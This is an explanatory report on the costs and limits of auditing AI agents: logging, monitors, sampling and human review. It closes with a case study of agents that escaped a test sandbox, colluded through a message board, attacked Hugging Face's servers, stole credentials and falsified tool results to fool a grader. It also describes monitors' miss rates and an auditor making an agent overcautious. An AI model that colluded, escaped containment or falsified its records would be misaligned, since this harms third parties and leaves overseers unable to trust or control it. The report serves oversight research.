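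### Checkpoint fees

A blockchain charges for each transaction according to the computing it needs, measured in units called *gas*. On a test network, Bindschaedler and colleagues measured an average of 91,800 units per checkpoint. They then assumed a price of $2,500 for one ether, the currency in which users pay for gas on Ethereum, and two prices for gas: 30 billionths of an ether per unit on the main Ethereum network, and 0.01 billionths on a cheaper network built on top of it. On the cheaper network, one checkpoint costs

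91,800 × 0.01 × 10⁻⁹ × $2,500 = $0.0023

and 1,000 of them cost $2.30. More frequent checkpoints cost more but leave less recent history for someone to rewrite unnoticed. For 100,000 actions, at one action per second, the choice looks like this:

| Actions per checkpoint | History at risk | Fees, cheaper network | Fees, main network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 seconds | $22.95 | $68,850 |
| 100 | 100 seconds | $2.30 | $6,885 |
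| 1,000 | About 17 minutes | $0.23 | $689 |

The gas figure is a measurement, but the prices are assumptions and can change quickly. If gas on the cheaper network cost ten times as much, the $2.30 would become $23, still a small expense for most firms. At the assumed prices, a checkpoint after each of the 100,000 actions would cost about $230 on the cheaper network and $688,500 on the main one, and preparing the checkpoints at 30 ms each would take 50 minutes. A firm that sends its checkpoints to a customer or a witness, instead of posting them on either network, pays little or nothing in fees.

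### Explanations that the agent writes

An operator can also require the agent to write down its plan, its reasons or the evidence it relied on. This uses **tokens**, the units of text a model reads and writes. The explanation also stays in the model's *context*, the text the model works from at each step, unless the harness removes it.

Suppose an agent takes 100,000 actions, in 500 runs of 200, and writes 100 tokens of explanation for each action. At 100 tokens a second, those 10 million extra tokens take nearly 28 hours to write, compared with 14 minutes for the gate and 5 seconds for the Flight Recorder.

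The model also has to read the explanations again. If nothing leaves the context, the first explanation in a run comes up at each of the next 199 steps, the second at 198, and so on. One run therefore adds

100 × (199 + 198 + … + 1) = 100 × 19,900 = 1.99 million tokens

of reading, and 500 runs add almost a billion. Providers can store text that a model has already processed, which makes it cheaper to reread, but by the end of each run the explanations still occupy 20,000 tokens of context that the agent could have used for its task.

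Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Waste Your Money?*, offer some indirect evidence on whether such writing helps the agent, though they did not test requiring agents to document their work. They had an AI judge find unnecessary text in an agent's reasoning, deleted it while the agent worked, and measured how many tasks the agent still solved. The deleted text included plans the agent kept restating and descriptions of actions it was about to take, which is much of what a running commentary would contain. They used the model Kimi-K3 because its full reasoning is visible, whereas the reasoning of Claude models was unavailable to them and Gemini 3.1 Pro provided only a summary.

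| Deleted from the reasoning | Coding tasks solved (SWE-bench Verified) | Tool-use tasks solved (MCP-Atlas) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 89.0% | 65.0% |
| Restatements and padding | 89.5% | 62.3% |
| All of it | 73.0% | 56.0% |

The setting in the middle row removed 41% of the reasoning on coding tasks and 46% on tool-use tasks, with little effect on success. Removing all the reasoning reduced success much more. The agent evidently needed to reason in writing, but much of the repetition helped it little.

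Zeng and colleagues found one exception in a separate test, where they deleted the supposedly unnecessary text once and then let the agent continue. When they did this after the first step of tool-use tasks, the share solved fell from 75.3% to 65.6%. Nine tasks went from solved to unsolved and none went the other way, which is unlikely to be chance. Deleting text after later steps made almost no difference. Text an agent writes at the start may therefore be useful even when it looks unnecessary.

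Reasoning can also save tokens. When Zeng and colleagues switched Kimi-K3's reasoning from off to low, total output fell by 1.48 million tokens and success improved slightly. With reasoning off, the model wrote about twelve times as much in its replies and tool calls on two of the four benchmarks. Going from low to high added 0.99 million tokens and raised success from 69.7% to 78.4%. The highest setting added 0.80 million more with no measurable improvement.

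These results favour a short plan at the start of a run over a comment on every action. They only weakly support any particular rule, though, because they come from deleting what a model chose to write, not from requiring it to write more. The agents in Smyth and colleagues' tests often skipped files. Requiring an agent to cite a passage from every file might make it open files it would otherwise skip, a benefit that deleting text could not reveal.

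As in Vispute and Kadam's system, no outside record can confirm that a stated reason was the real one. An operator that wants explanations mainly for auditors could have the harness store them and then remove them from the context, which would avoid most of the rereading.

### Personal data, secrets and deletion

A complete log contains copies of whatever the agent read and wrote. The log of an agent that answers customers' emails contains names, addresses and complaints, and a coding agent's log may contain unreleased source code and passwords that someone left in a file. The original systems may each have had their own access controls, but the log gathers their contents in one place, so a thief could steal the log instead of breaking into the mail system, the customer database and the code repository.

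Encryption reduces this risk, but anyone who stole both the Flight Recorder's master secret and the encrypted content could read everything.

Another way to reduce the risk is to record less. *Mandato*, like Sharif's draft, logs only hashes of sensitive details. Each hash would need a secret mixed in to stop an attacker from guessing short values.

Recording less can also make a claim impossible to check. Nian and colleagues treat privacy as a limit on how auditors may collect and keep evidence, rather than as part of auditability itself. If the firm protected privacy by deleting the recipients' addresses from its logs of the March emails, nobody could tell whether each email went to the person named in the grant. Hashing the addresses would preserve that check, provided the gateway and the authorisation server used the same secret, because the auditor only has to see that two hashes match.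 The hashes would not show whether an address was outside the firm, which determines whether the policy applies, but the gateway could record that separately.

How long to keep the data is harder to settle. datenschutz-notizen's *AI logging under the EU AI Act* describes the six-month minimum as a legal baseline for firms' retention schedules. Data protection law can require a firm to delete personal data sooner, and Article 26 lets that law override the minimum. Other rules give firms reasons to keep logs longer. For the AI systems it supervises, the EU's AI Office can order a firm to retain any data needed to assess compliance, and it has five years from an infringement to impose a fine. A firm that deleted its logs after six months could not use them in its defence during the remaining four and a half years.

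The AI Office's inspectors can also copy a firm's records, including any trade secrets in its logs, but the Act allows the Office to use what it collects only for the Act's purposes. A customer's auditor would have no such limit unless the contract imposed one.

Firms can delete one person's data from a protected log, but they can easily do it wrong. A common method is to destroy the key to the encrypted content. In the Flight Recorder, destroying a single event's key doesn't work because the operator can recalculate it from the batch key. Bindschaedler and colleagues therefore advise destroying or replacing the batch key, but this makes all 100 events in the batch unreadable unless the operator first re-encrypts the other 99. Their formula also suggests that anyone who still has the master secret could recreate the batch key, which is calculated from that secret and the batch's number. It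 is safer to delete the encrypted content itself, as *aiAuthZ* does, along with any backups.

Even then, the log would show which tool the agent used and when, which might be enough to identify someone. Bindschaedler and colleagues don't claim that their method satisfies data protection law. The blockchain poses little difficulty for data protection, because it holds only hashes that each cover a whole batch.

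### Searching the log after an incident

In return, recording gives a firm a better chance of finding out what happened. Bindschaedler and colleagues tested this by planting failures in synthetic logs, then searching for them by words in the plain text log and by values in the eight fields. They measured *precision*, the share of results that were relevant.

In the first scenario, a malicious instruction in a document led an agent to take a harmful action. A word search for the safety check on that action returned 79 entries, only one of which was relevant (a precision of 0.013). A search for the agent that had delegated the action returned all 13 entries that mentioned delegation, and only one was relevant (0.077). The word search could not reconstruct the chain of events from the document to the harm. Looking up the fields gave a precision of 1 on all five questions about the incident and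 missed no relevant entries.

The difference was smaller in the second scenario, where an agent acted on the live system because of a configuration mistake. A word search for "staging", the name of the test environment, returned two entries, one of them relevant. In the third scenario, two organisations disagreed about whether an action had been authorised. Every version of the log contained the answer, but only the one with published checkpoints let an outsider verify it without trusting either side.

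If an investigator needs a minute to read each entry, the word search for the safety check takes 79 minutes and the field lookup takes one. In a log of 100,000 actions, the saving could be much larger. But the team planted the failures and wrote the questions, so they knew which fields would be useful. They also compared their system with a basic word search, and many firms already have better tools for searching logs. No investigator worked on a real incident, and the team did not measure how long anyone took.

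The search results depended on the named fields, not the cryptography. The version with eight fields and no hash chain answered the questions about the first incident just as well, and it was also the fastest in the delay test, at 6 µs per event. A firm that trusts its own staff and mainly wants to investigate accidents could therefore get most of this benefit by adding about 200 bytes per action. It would need the chain and the checkpoints once outsiders had to rely on the log.

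Named fields also make it easier to delete records selectively. The name of a safety rule, the version of a tool and the identity of the requesting agent are short and rarely personal. A firm could keep these for years and delete the text of each email much sooner. After that, it could no longer show what an email had disclosed.

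## What checking the records costs, and how much to check

An AI model that checks an agent's work can need more computing than the agent. In *The Agent Knew* (2026), a monitor that judged each action used, at minimum, 4 to 8 times as much computing as the agent's turn. For agents that activate only part of their network for each token, it used 41 to 64 times as much. Each check took about 33 seconds, while the agents took 6 to 30 seconds per turn.

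Much of the cost comes from reading. According to *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026), the price of checking a run is mainly the tokens the verifier reads plus the tokens it writes, each multiplied by its own price. Suppose a run has 200 messages of 500 tokens each. A verifier that reads each message once reads 100,000 tokens. A verifier that rereads the whole run so far at every message reads

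500 × (1 + 2 + … + 200) = 500 × 20,100 = 10.05 million tokens,

and a run twice as long would need about four times as much reading. An operator that can't afford to check every action can check only those that a cheap filter selects, check a random sample of runs, or wait until something goes wrong.

### Checking every action or only those a filter selects

Zhang, Yang and Xu (2026), in *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces*, tested a filter of fixed rules. Some rules match a single action, such as a certain kind of shell command, and others match a sequence, such as reading sensitive data and then sending something out. When a rule matches, an AI auditor, Claude Sonnet 5.5, reads the agent's recent history and judges the action benign, suspicious or malicious. One "malicious" verdict or three "suspicious" ones flag the run. Another copy of the model tuned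 the rules and the auditor's instructions by studying earlier mistakes.

The test set had 81 unsafe and 68 safe runs from OpenAgentSafety, a public benchmark of office tasks.

| What the auditor checked | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Checks per run | Tokens per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every action | 81.5% | 11.8% | 8.15 | 47,800 |
| Actions chosen by the untuned filter | 37.0% | 13.2% | 6.64 | 34,000 |
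| Actions chosen by the tuned filter | 72.8% | 5.9% | 2.33 | 14,600 |

The tuned filter used 69% fewer tokens than full auditing. Full auditing caught ten unsafe runs that the filtered version missed, but missed three others that the filtered version caught. In five of the ten, the filter skipped the action that had led full auditing to flag the run. These actions were a software upgrade, a Python call that was not on the filter's keyword list, a final report and two browser clicks. The log recorded each click as a number, without the button's text, so the filter could not identify what the agent had clicked. In the other five, the auditor checked the relevant actions but judged them too mildly to flag the run.

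Both detection rates include cases where the auditor gave no verdict. The model's provider refused some audit requests, apparently because the logs contained harmful material, and the team counted every refusal as a detection. In one case, the word "silently" in the agent's task was enough to cause a refusal. Of the filtered version's 59 detections, 14 were only refusals. Without refusals, the detection rate would be at least 55.6% for the filtered version and at least 64.2% for full auditing. Treating a refusal as an alarm is a safe default, but someone else then has to work out what the agent did.

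The lower false-alarm rate is less certain than the saving in tokens. It is based on four flagged runs out of 68, compared with eight for full auditing. On a separate validation set of 33 safe runs, the tuned filter's false-alarm rate was 24.2%. The team also excluded runs on which the benchmark's two labels disagreed, so the test contained few borderline cases.

### When unsafe runs are rare

More than half of the test runs were unsafe, but most firms would expect far fewer. Suppose an operator has 10,000 runs, of which 100 (1%) are unsafe. The table below shows what the results would be if the measured rates still hold. The last row is for full auditing of a random 5% of runs.

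| Policy | Unsafe runs caught | False alarms | Flags that are correct | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check every action | 82 | 1,170 | 1 in 15 | 478 million |
| Check what the tuned filter selects | 73 | 580 | 1 in 9 | 146 million |
| Check every action in 5% of runs | 4 | 58 | 1 in 15 | 24 million |

Full auditing catches nine more unsafe runs than the filter does, but it uses 332 million more tokens and raises 590 more false alarms. That is about 37 million tokens and 65 false alarms for each extra unsafe run caught. If a person spends ten minutes on each false alarm, full auditing takes 195 hours of their time and filtering takes 97. But at the false-alarm rate from the validation set, the filter would raise about 2,400 false alarms, twice as many as full auditing.

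The way Zhang, Yang and Xu tuned the filter doesn't account for how rare unsafe runs are. They chose rules that maximised

detection rate − false-alarm rate − 0.1 × relative token cost.

This score gives equal weight to a percentage point of detection and a percentage point of false alarms. If 1% of runs are unsafe, a one-point change in the false alarm rate affects 99 times as many runs as a one-point change in the detection rate. A firm using the method would have to choose its own weights.

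The token saving probably carries over to mostly safe traffic. In two simulated systems with ten attacks and ten harmless runs each, the filter cut tokens by 82% and 86%, mainly because it almost never triggered on the harmless runs. Full and filtered auditing both flagged all 20 attacks with no false alarms. *StepShield* (2026) found a similar saving with a different filter, whose fixed rules decided 74% of steps without calling a model. At $0.0003 per model check, checking 1,000 steps cost about 8 cents instead of 30. The saving hardly changed when the share of rogue runs rose from 1% to 20%.

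A fast filter is worth having only if it picks out bad cases better than chance. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) describes one that takes 7 millionths of a second per run and makes no model calls. In a live test, it withheld the agent's answer on 186 tasks. In a comparison run without the filter, the agent got 100 of those tasks wrong, while 186 tasks chosen at random would have included about 130 wrong answers. Random variation between the two runs accounts for some of that difference, but the test gave no evidence that the filter selected wrong answers.

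### How auditing makes the agent itself more expensive

An AI auditor's own tokens can account for less than half of the cost that auditing adds. In *AgentPrivArena*, Wang and Zhang (2026) gave agents 389 tasks that involved email, chat, calendars and other services containing private information. An AI auditor listed the facts each agent read and who could appropriately receive them. Before the agent sent anything, the auditor approved the message, asked for less detail or blocked it.

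Averaged over five models, agents disclosed something they should not have in 46.8% of tasks without auditing and 17.8% with it. The average helpfulness of their work hardly changed, from 2.60 to 2.59 out of 3. Three AI judges scored both measures, and no person checked their verdicts.

Total tokens per task rose from 37,000 to 76,600. The auditor used 18,100 of the additional 39,600, and the agent used the other 21,500, mostly because the auditor's list and notes stayed in the agent's context and it reread them at every step. Preventing each leak therefore took about 137,000 tokens.

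The auditor's share of the increase is larger in money than in tokens, because the auditor wrote 10,000 tokens per task and the agent only 1,700, and providers usually charge more for writing than for reading. If a written token costs five times as much as a token read, auditing nearly triples the bill instead of doubling it, and the auditor accounts for most of the increase. An operator could try to save money by keeping the auditor's notes out of the agent's context, but the agent might then repeat messages that the auditor would reject.

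Auditing can also do indirect harm by making agents too cautious. In one task, a colleague asked in a public channel about a patient's appointment. The auditor rejected two drafts, including one that only confirmed the date, and the agent finally replied that it could not share the details there. That protected the patient but did not answer the question. Overall, such failures were no more common with auditing than without it. Helpfulness was scored zero for 11.1% of audited actions and 12.4% of unaudited ones.

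An alternative was to tell the agents to be careful with private information. This reduced token use by 35%, because the agents explored less, but they still leaked private information in 43.0% of tasks.

### Checking during a run or after it

A check during a run can stop the next action, but the agent may have to wait for it. In *AgentForesight*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to read a run after every step and raise an alarm at the first error that would make the task fail. They compared it with larger general-purpose models on runs that averaged 11.5 steps.

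| Verifier | Seconds per check | Price per 1,000 checks | Safe runs flagged | Failed runs where it found the exact step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentForesight-7B | 1.03 | Own hardware | 2.4% | 59.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 25.77 | $2.97 | 43.2% | 54.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.61 | $3.69 | 85.8% | 38.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.28 | $1.83 | 68.6% | 33.1% |

The small model would add about 12 seconds to an average run, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro about 5 minutes. Either commercial model would cost only a few cents, so delay and false alarms matter more here than price. The small model had an advantage because it was trained on runs from the same collection. It still found the exact step more often than the others on a separate benchmark, but that benchmark contains only failed runs, so it can't be used to measure false alarms.

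Checking every step also gives a verifier many chances to be wrong. If errors are independent, a gate with Aegis's false-alarm rate of 1.2% would interrupt about 91% of harmless 200-call runs at least once (1 − 0.988²⁰⁰).

Waiting for an incident avoids all of this for runs where nothing goes wrong. The verifier can then examine the few runs that matter in more depth, though this is still hard. For *SearchAuditor*, Liang, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected 1,243 failed runs by agents that answer difficult questions by searching the web. The auditor had to find the step where the run went wrong, name the cause and propose a repair. The table gives the results with GPT-5.5 as the auditor. The team measured time and tokens on a sample of 100 runs.

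| Method | All three correct | Seconds per run | Tokens read per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the whole run once | 26.6% | 38.5 | 68,900 |
| Read step by step, rereading each time | 21.5% | 326 | 858,800 |
| SearchAuditor: three separate reviews, then a decision | 32.3% | 214 | 275,600 |

Rereading at every step used over twelve times as many tokens as a single reading and gave worse results. SearchAuditor did better than either, but it used about four times as many tokens as a single reading to get six more diagnoses right per hundred. The auditors were also told that every run had failed, which a firm would know only after someone noticed the failure.

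In these failed runs, the agents generated 47% of their tokens after the decisive error. Stopping each run at that error would have saved those tokens. The savings could offset the compute used for a lot of checking when agents fail often, as these did, but not when only 1% of runs fail.

The bigger problem with waiting is that some incidents, like the missing airline refund in Advani's data, might never be discovered. A serious incident may also need a much more expensive investigation by people, such as the one the evaluation organisation METR carried out into the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

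### Checking a random sample

Suppose an auditor checks a random share *s* of runs and detects a share *d* of the violations in them. The chance of catching any particular violation is *sd*. If there are *k* violations in separate runs, the chance of catching at least one is

1 − (1 − *sd*)ᵏ

With *s* = 5% and *d* = 80%, the auditor has a 4% chance (*sd*) of catching any one violation, but an 87% chance of catching at least one of fifty (1 − 0.96⁵⁰). On average, the first violation caught would be the agent's 25th.

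Sampling is therefore reasonable for faults that recur and do little harm each time, such as a habit of skipping files, because the operator can fix the cause once the auditor has found one case. But sampling is nearly useless against a single irreversible act, such as deleting the only copy of a database. There is a 96% chance that nobody catches it, and any check after the run comes too late to prevent the damage.

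The 87% figure also holds only if the verifier's errors are independent. Suppose instead that the verifier always recognises 80% of fault types and never recognises the rest. If all fifty violations are of one type, the chance of catching at least one falls to 74%, and a larger sample cannot raise it above 80%. If all fifty happen in one run, the auditor has only a 5% chance of looking at that run.

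A random sample can also measure how often violations happen. If an auditor checks 500 runs and finds none, and the detection rate really is 80%, the operator can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.75% of runs contain a violation, or about 75 in 10,000. Runs chosen by a filter can't provide this estimate because they were selected for looking suspicious. An operator that uses a filter could also check a random sample of the runs the filter doesn't flag, to find out what it misses.

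### Whether checks deter agents

Random checks also deter people from misbehaving, because they might be caught. Robert Townsend's *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification* (1979) analyses a related problem, in which an investor can't see how much a business has earned without paying for an audit. If the audits cannot be random, the best contract resembles a loan. The owner pays a fixed amount, and the investor audits only when the owner reports earning too little to pay it. The investor can skip the other audits because an owner who pays in full gains nothing by lying.

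This arrangement doesn't transfer easily to agents. An agent's false report is usually "done", and most successful runs end with the same report. An operator who checked only the runs in which the agent reported a problem would therefore miss most of the false reports, while checking every "done" would mean checking nearly every run.

Random audits avoid that difficulty if there is a penalty. Someone who gains *g* from a violation and pays a penalty *F* when caught will come out behind on average if

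*s* × *d* × *F* > *g*

If *sd* is 4%, the penalty has to be more than 25 times the gain. A firm that saves $1,000 by skipping approvals would have to face a fine of more than $25,000.

Random checks backed by fines can deter an operator or the company that sells the agent, because a firm has money to lose. They are much less likely to deter the agent itself, because a model owns nothing and normally carries no memory of one run into the next. Many violations are mistakes, which the threat of a check does not prevent. None of the studies above tested whether telling an agent about random checks changes its behaviour, but the small effect of Wang and Zhang's privacy instruction is not encouraging.

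Developers could instead penalise violations during training, which might make the agent either more careful or better at avoiding detection. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues did not use their verifier's alarms to train the agents, citing a warning by Baker and colleagues that rewarding a model according to a monitor's verdict can teach it to hide its misbehaviour.

### How well people review

Reading agents' records takes people a long time. The failed runs that Liang and colleagues collected averaged 65,100 tokens, or roughly 49,000 words. Someone reading 240 words a minute would need more than three hours to read a run of that length. Reading every run from start to finish would have taken too long, so the team had an AI model suggest where the errors might be before its four annotators began.

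Short requests for approval are quicker to read, but people stop paying attention to them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study of 1,053 paid testers who used the company's coding agent. During each session, the researchers replaced one approval request with a clearly dangerous command, and 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

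Anthropic was promoting the classifier when it published these figures, and the testers had little at stake because they were not working on their own code. In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's requests. They are not necessarily careless, since most commands are probably safe. But they reject 39% of Claude's plans, which suggests that they look harder at a few important decisions than at many small ones.

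Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a two-stage classifier. A quick check flags actions that might be dangerous, and a slower check reviews only those. The second stage reduced the false-alarm rate from 8.5% to 0.4% on 10,000 real tool calls. But on 52 real cases where the agent had overstepped, it raised the share of misses from 6.6% to 17%. Anthropic advises against using the classifier in place of careful human review of high-stakes systems.

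The miss rate can be far higher on difficult cases. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports a separate test on 128 deliberately ambiguous situations, in which the classifier missed 81% of the actions it should have blocked. Many of the missed actions were file edits inside the project, which the system allows without sending them to the classifier.

People can also review only what an automated check sends them. Over five months, OpenAI monitored tens of millions of runs by its own coding agents, and about 1,000 produced moderate alerts that went to its staff, according to SecurityBrief New Zealand. Many of those alerts came from deliberate tests. The monitor flagged every case that employees separately reported, but nobody knows how many cases both missed. It also checked actions only after they happened, so it could not block them.

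### When a check pays

A check is worth making if the harm it can be expected to prevent is greater than everything it costs:

*p* × *d* × *H* > *c* + *w* + (1 − *p*) × *f* × *A*

Here *p* is the chance that the action is harmful, *d* is the detection rate, and *H* is the harm that the check can still prevent. The check costs *c* to run, and the delay costs *w*. The false-alarm rate is *f*, and each false alarm costs *A* to handle.

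Suppose the agent that pays bills gets one payment in 1,000 wrong, and the firm can't recover the money. The verifier detects 80% of wrong payments and wrongly flags 2% of correct ones. Each check costs 1 cent, plus 2 cents for the delay, and each false alarm takes ten minutes of a person's time, which costs $10 at $60 an hour. For a $980 payment, checking prevents an expected loss of 0.001 × 0.8 × $980, or 78 cents. The total expected cost of checking is 23 cents, of which 20 cents is for false alarms. Checking is therefore worthwhile for this payment and for any other above about $290.

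More checks are worthwhile when false alarms cost less. When Claude Code's classifier blocks an action, the agent usually tries another way, and a person steps in only after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. If the bill-paying agent handled false alarms this way and each cost 1 cent, checking would be worth its cost for any payment above about $38.

The rule also helps in choosing between full and filtered auditing. In the example of 10,000 runs, full auditing used 37 million more tokens and raised 65 more false alarms for each extra unsafe run it caught. At $3 per million tokens and $10 per false alarm, each extra catch cost about $760. Full auditing would be worth the extra money only if catching an unsafe run prevented more than $760 of harm on average.

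If the rule makes one action worth checking, it makes every other action with the same risk worth checking too, so it gives no reason to check at random. Random sampling is worthwhile only if it measures how often violations happen, exposes faults that will recur or deters the operator.

The timing of a check affects *H*. If the firm checks the $980 payment a day later, the money has gone, and the check can prevent only later mistakes. An operator should therefore check irreversible actions before they happen, and check all of them if the possible loss is large enough. It can check reversible actions afterwards, without making the agent wait. Even if it checks every payment beforehand, a verifier with an 80% detection rate misses one wrong payment in five, so a limit on what the agent may pay would still be useful.

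The firm might also want a person to review a $50,000 transfer. With the same one-in-1,000 risk, a ten-minute review that costs $10 pays for itself only if the reviewer catches at least 20% of wrong transfers. The testers in Anthropic's study caught 13.6%. Reviewers might be much more attentive if the firm asks for approval only a few times a day, and the firm could test this by planting an occasional false transfer among the real ones.

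## A case: the investigation of the agents that attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was using a set of tasks called ExploitGym to test how well its models could exploit software flaws. It ran tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to work separately and without internet access. Many of the tasks were impossible to solve in the intended way. About 1,200 agents found a way to leave messages for one another, and roughly 700 of them tried to cheat on the test by joining an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They ran commands on its production servers, took credentials, and read some private data and code before Hugging Face locked them out on 13 July.

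Nobody had watched the agents do this, so Hugging Face, OpenAI and a small outside team each had to use records to work out what had happened.

### Hugging Face's reconstruction

At first, Hugging Face did not know whose agents had attacked it. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported a break-in by an autonomous AI system running on an unknown model. The company had recovered some of the agents' logs from an outside machine that the agents had used as a base, and it compared these with its platform's logs. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes the resulting timeline, which covers only the actions that the company could recover, about 17,600 between 9 and 13 July.

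A person spending one minute on each action would need about 293 hours, more than seven working weeks. Hugging Face used AI models to do the analysis in hours. It first tried commercial models, but their providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. Zhang, Yang and Xu's AI auditor ran into similar refusals. Hugging Face then switched to GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download, and ran it on its own machines. This also avoided sending the stolen credentials in the logs outside the company.

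OpenAI discovered its side of the incident separately. Its technical report of August 2026 describes an alert on 19 July about unusual activity in OpenAI's internal systems. The next day, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with another company. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials and had found the same storage account in its own investigation. The two firms could connect the incidents because each had records that the other did not control.

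OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led it to respond sooner. On 27 June, responders to an earlier alert had found ExploitGym agents using an internal server as a message board, and the staff on call advised that the run did not have to stop. On 5 July, after an outage, responders found that someone had gained administrator control of that server. They replaced it, and the cyber tests resumed on 7 July. The problem was that the leaders responsible for handling incidents did not know about the message board or realise why it mattered, not that a record was missing.

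### The terms of the outside investigation

The outside team consisted of Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another nonprofit that works on AI safety. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that they spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free computing credits from OpenAI.

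OpenAI and the team agreed on seven questions, including what the agents did, how they reasoned, how they worked together and whether they concealed anything. OpenAI set the period to be investigated as 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the evidence dates from 7 July or later. The team could not investigate how training had produced the behaviour, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or how well OpenAI's safeguards and its own inquiry had worked. The agents' later break-in to OpenAI's infrastructure was also out of scope.

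The investigators could request data but not retrieve it themselves. They interviewed nine OpenAI researchers. They could not run experiments on the unreleased model that powered about 95% of the agents involved. OpenAI said it had also closed the model to its own researchers.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report. The private version had more than 100 verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 of them to be published, and the team paraphrased some of the others. The two sides agreed that the report could state whether the redactions mattered. According to that statement, OpenAI redacted nothing else important to the conclusions, except where the text notes this.

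OpenAI also commented on the drafts, and the team made corrections and changed the emphasis and tone. METR acknowledges that it depends on good relations with AI companies, and that the investigators did not want to discourage other firms from inviting outsiders in. They write that these concerns affected some judgement calls during drafting and redaction, but that they stand by their conclusions.

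### Testing whether the transcripts were complete

The team had two main sources of evidence. One was a copy of the agents' message board, with more than 70,000 messages and files. The other was a set of transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and written reasoning.

During the first visit, OpenAI supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the second visit, the investigators tested how much was missing by picking 100 messages at random from the board and looking for the transcripts of the agents that had written them. Fifteen concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the investigators could find transcripts for only three of those. OpenAI repeated the test on a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the agents' activity.

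OpenAI then searched for runs that had used the message board and supplied a much larger set, bringing the total to about 1,300. In a new sample of 100 messages, the team found the exact action behind 93 and the probable author of six more, but could not identify an author for the last one.

The message board gave the team the independent count that an auditor needs to test whether records are complete. The team concluded that the agents in its transcripts were responsible for well over 95% of the activity on the board. The best estimate from its sample of 100 messages is 99%, but a sample of that size supports 95% confidence only that the share was above about 95%. The test could not detect agents that never used the board, because both the messages and most of the transcripts were selected through it. The team concluded that other channels carried a small minority of the communication,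 but it had to look for them mostly in the transcripts of agents that had used the main board.

Most transcripts also lacked a small part of the agent's run. When an agent's sandbox was reset to an earlier state, the transcript lost everything the agent had done since that state. The team estimated that resets erased 3% to 4% of what the agents did after finding the board. Some transcripts also ended early. The team thinks it had a little over 90% of the activity on the board.

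The transcripts gave approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions, and OpenAI said it could not reconstruct these in the time available. The investigators estimated the missing times from moments when an agent saw the current time. To test the method, they hid known times and estimated them from the others. Across about 139,000 tests, the median error was 12 seconds and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes, but the worst was about nine hours off. Known times tend to cluster, so the typical error is probably larger in the gaps between clusters. The estimates are accurate enough to establish on which day the attack grew, but not always which of two agents acted first.

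### False results in the transcripts

Agents had falsified tool results in at least 96 transcripts, or about 7%. They believed that an automated grader would read their transcripts to check whether they had solved the task in the permitted way, but OpenAI was not using such a grader. All the falsifications the team found were small, obvious tests, and the team saw no sign that an agent had used them to hide a larger operation.

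The 7% figure is probably too low. It comes from an AI model's search, which missed several cases that the investigators came across. More careful falsifications would also have been harder to find.

OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed to manipulate the record of tool use affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. But the transcripts it gave the METR team contained false results. Both can be true if OpenAI meant that no agent changed an entry after it was recorded, since METR found no successful case of that either. Even so, a monitor that read those transcripts would have read the false results, and a hash chain would not have exposed them as false.

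OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, one day after agents had gained administrator access to the system it ran on, so the agents could have altered it first. The investigators found no successful edits during the period they studied and thought significant changes were unlikely, but they could not rule out changes on 19 July because they had no transcripts from that day.

### Why an involved model did most of the reading

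Many of the transcripts were several million tokens long. Even if they had averaged one million, a person reading 240 words a minute would have needed about 68,000 hours, or 34 working years, to read all 1,300. OpenAI eventually let the team process 400 million tokens a minute, enough for AI models to read the same amount in just over three minutes.

The investigators therefore delegated most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model that about 5% of the agents involved in the attack had used. OpenAI gave the team free credits for the model and let them use it without the safety filters that had initially blocked the analysis. A reader on the forum LessWrong pointed out that the report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, does not make clear whether the team could have used models from other companies.

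The team ran twelve searches over all the transcripts, each for one kind of behaviour, such as deceiving people or tampering with transcripts. For each stretch of text, the model listed the relevant entries, explained them and rated their importance from 1 to 5. Another AI agent then read the highest-rated entries and a random sample of the rest, and wrote up its conclusions. The AI agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, and the investigators did not have time to read much of what some searches found.

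GPT-5.6 Sol often accepted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code and gave it a harmless-sounding description. The AI reader's account did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second AI reader, which the team asked to review the case, suggested the first had been too harsh because other agents on the message board had approved the change. Wijk called the AI analysis "very credulous" in a New York Times article carried by The Indian Express.

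The readers also made ordinary mistakes. One overlooked a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. An early search for deception missed the falsified tool results, which the team discovered only on its third visit.

To check this work, the investigators themselves read many messages, along with selected passages from many transcripts, and sometimes had a second AI agent review the first one's conclusions. They also obtained the true times of 20 actions from OpenAI to compare with their estimates. But AI readers had chosen most of the passages that people checked, and the passages were often hard to understand without much more context. METR concedes that the team had to defer substantially to the AI readers.

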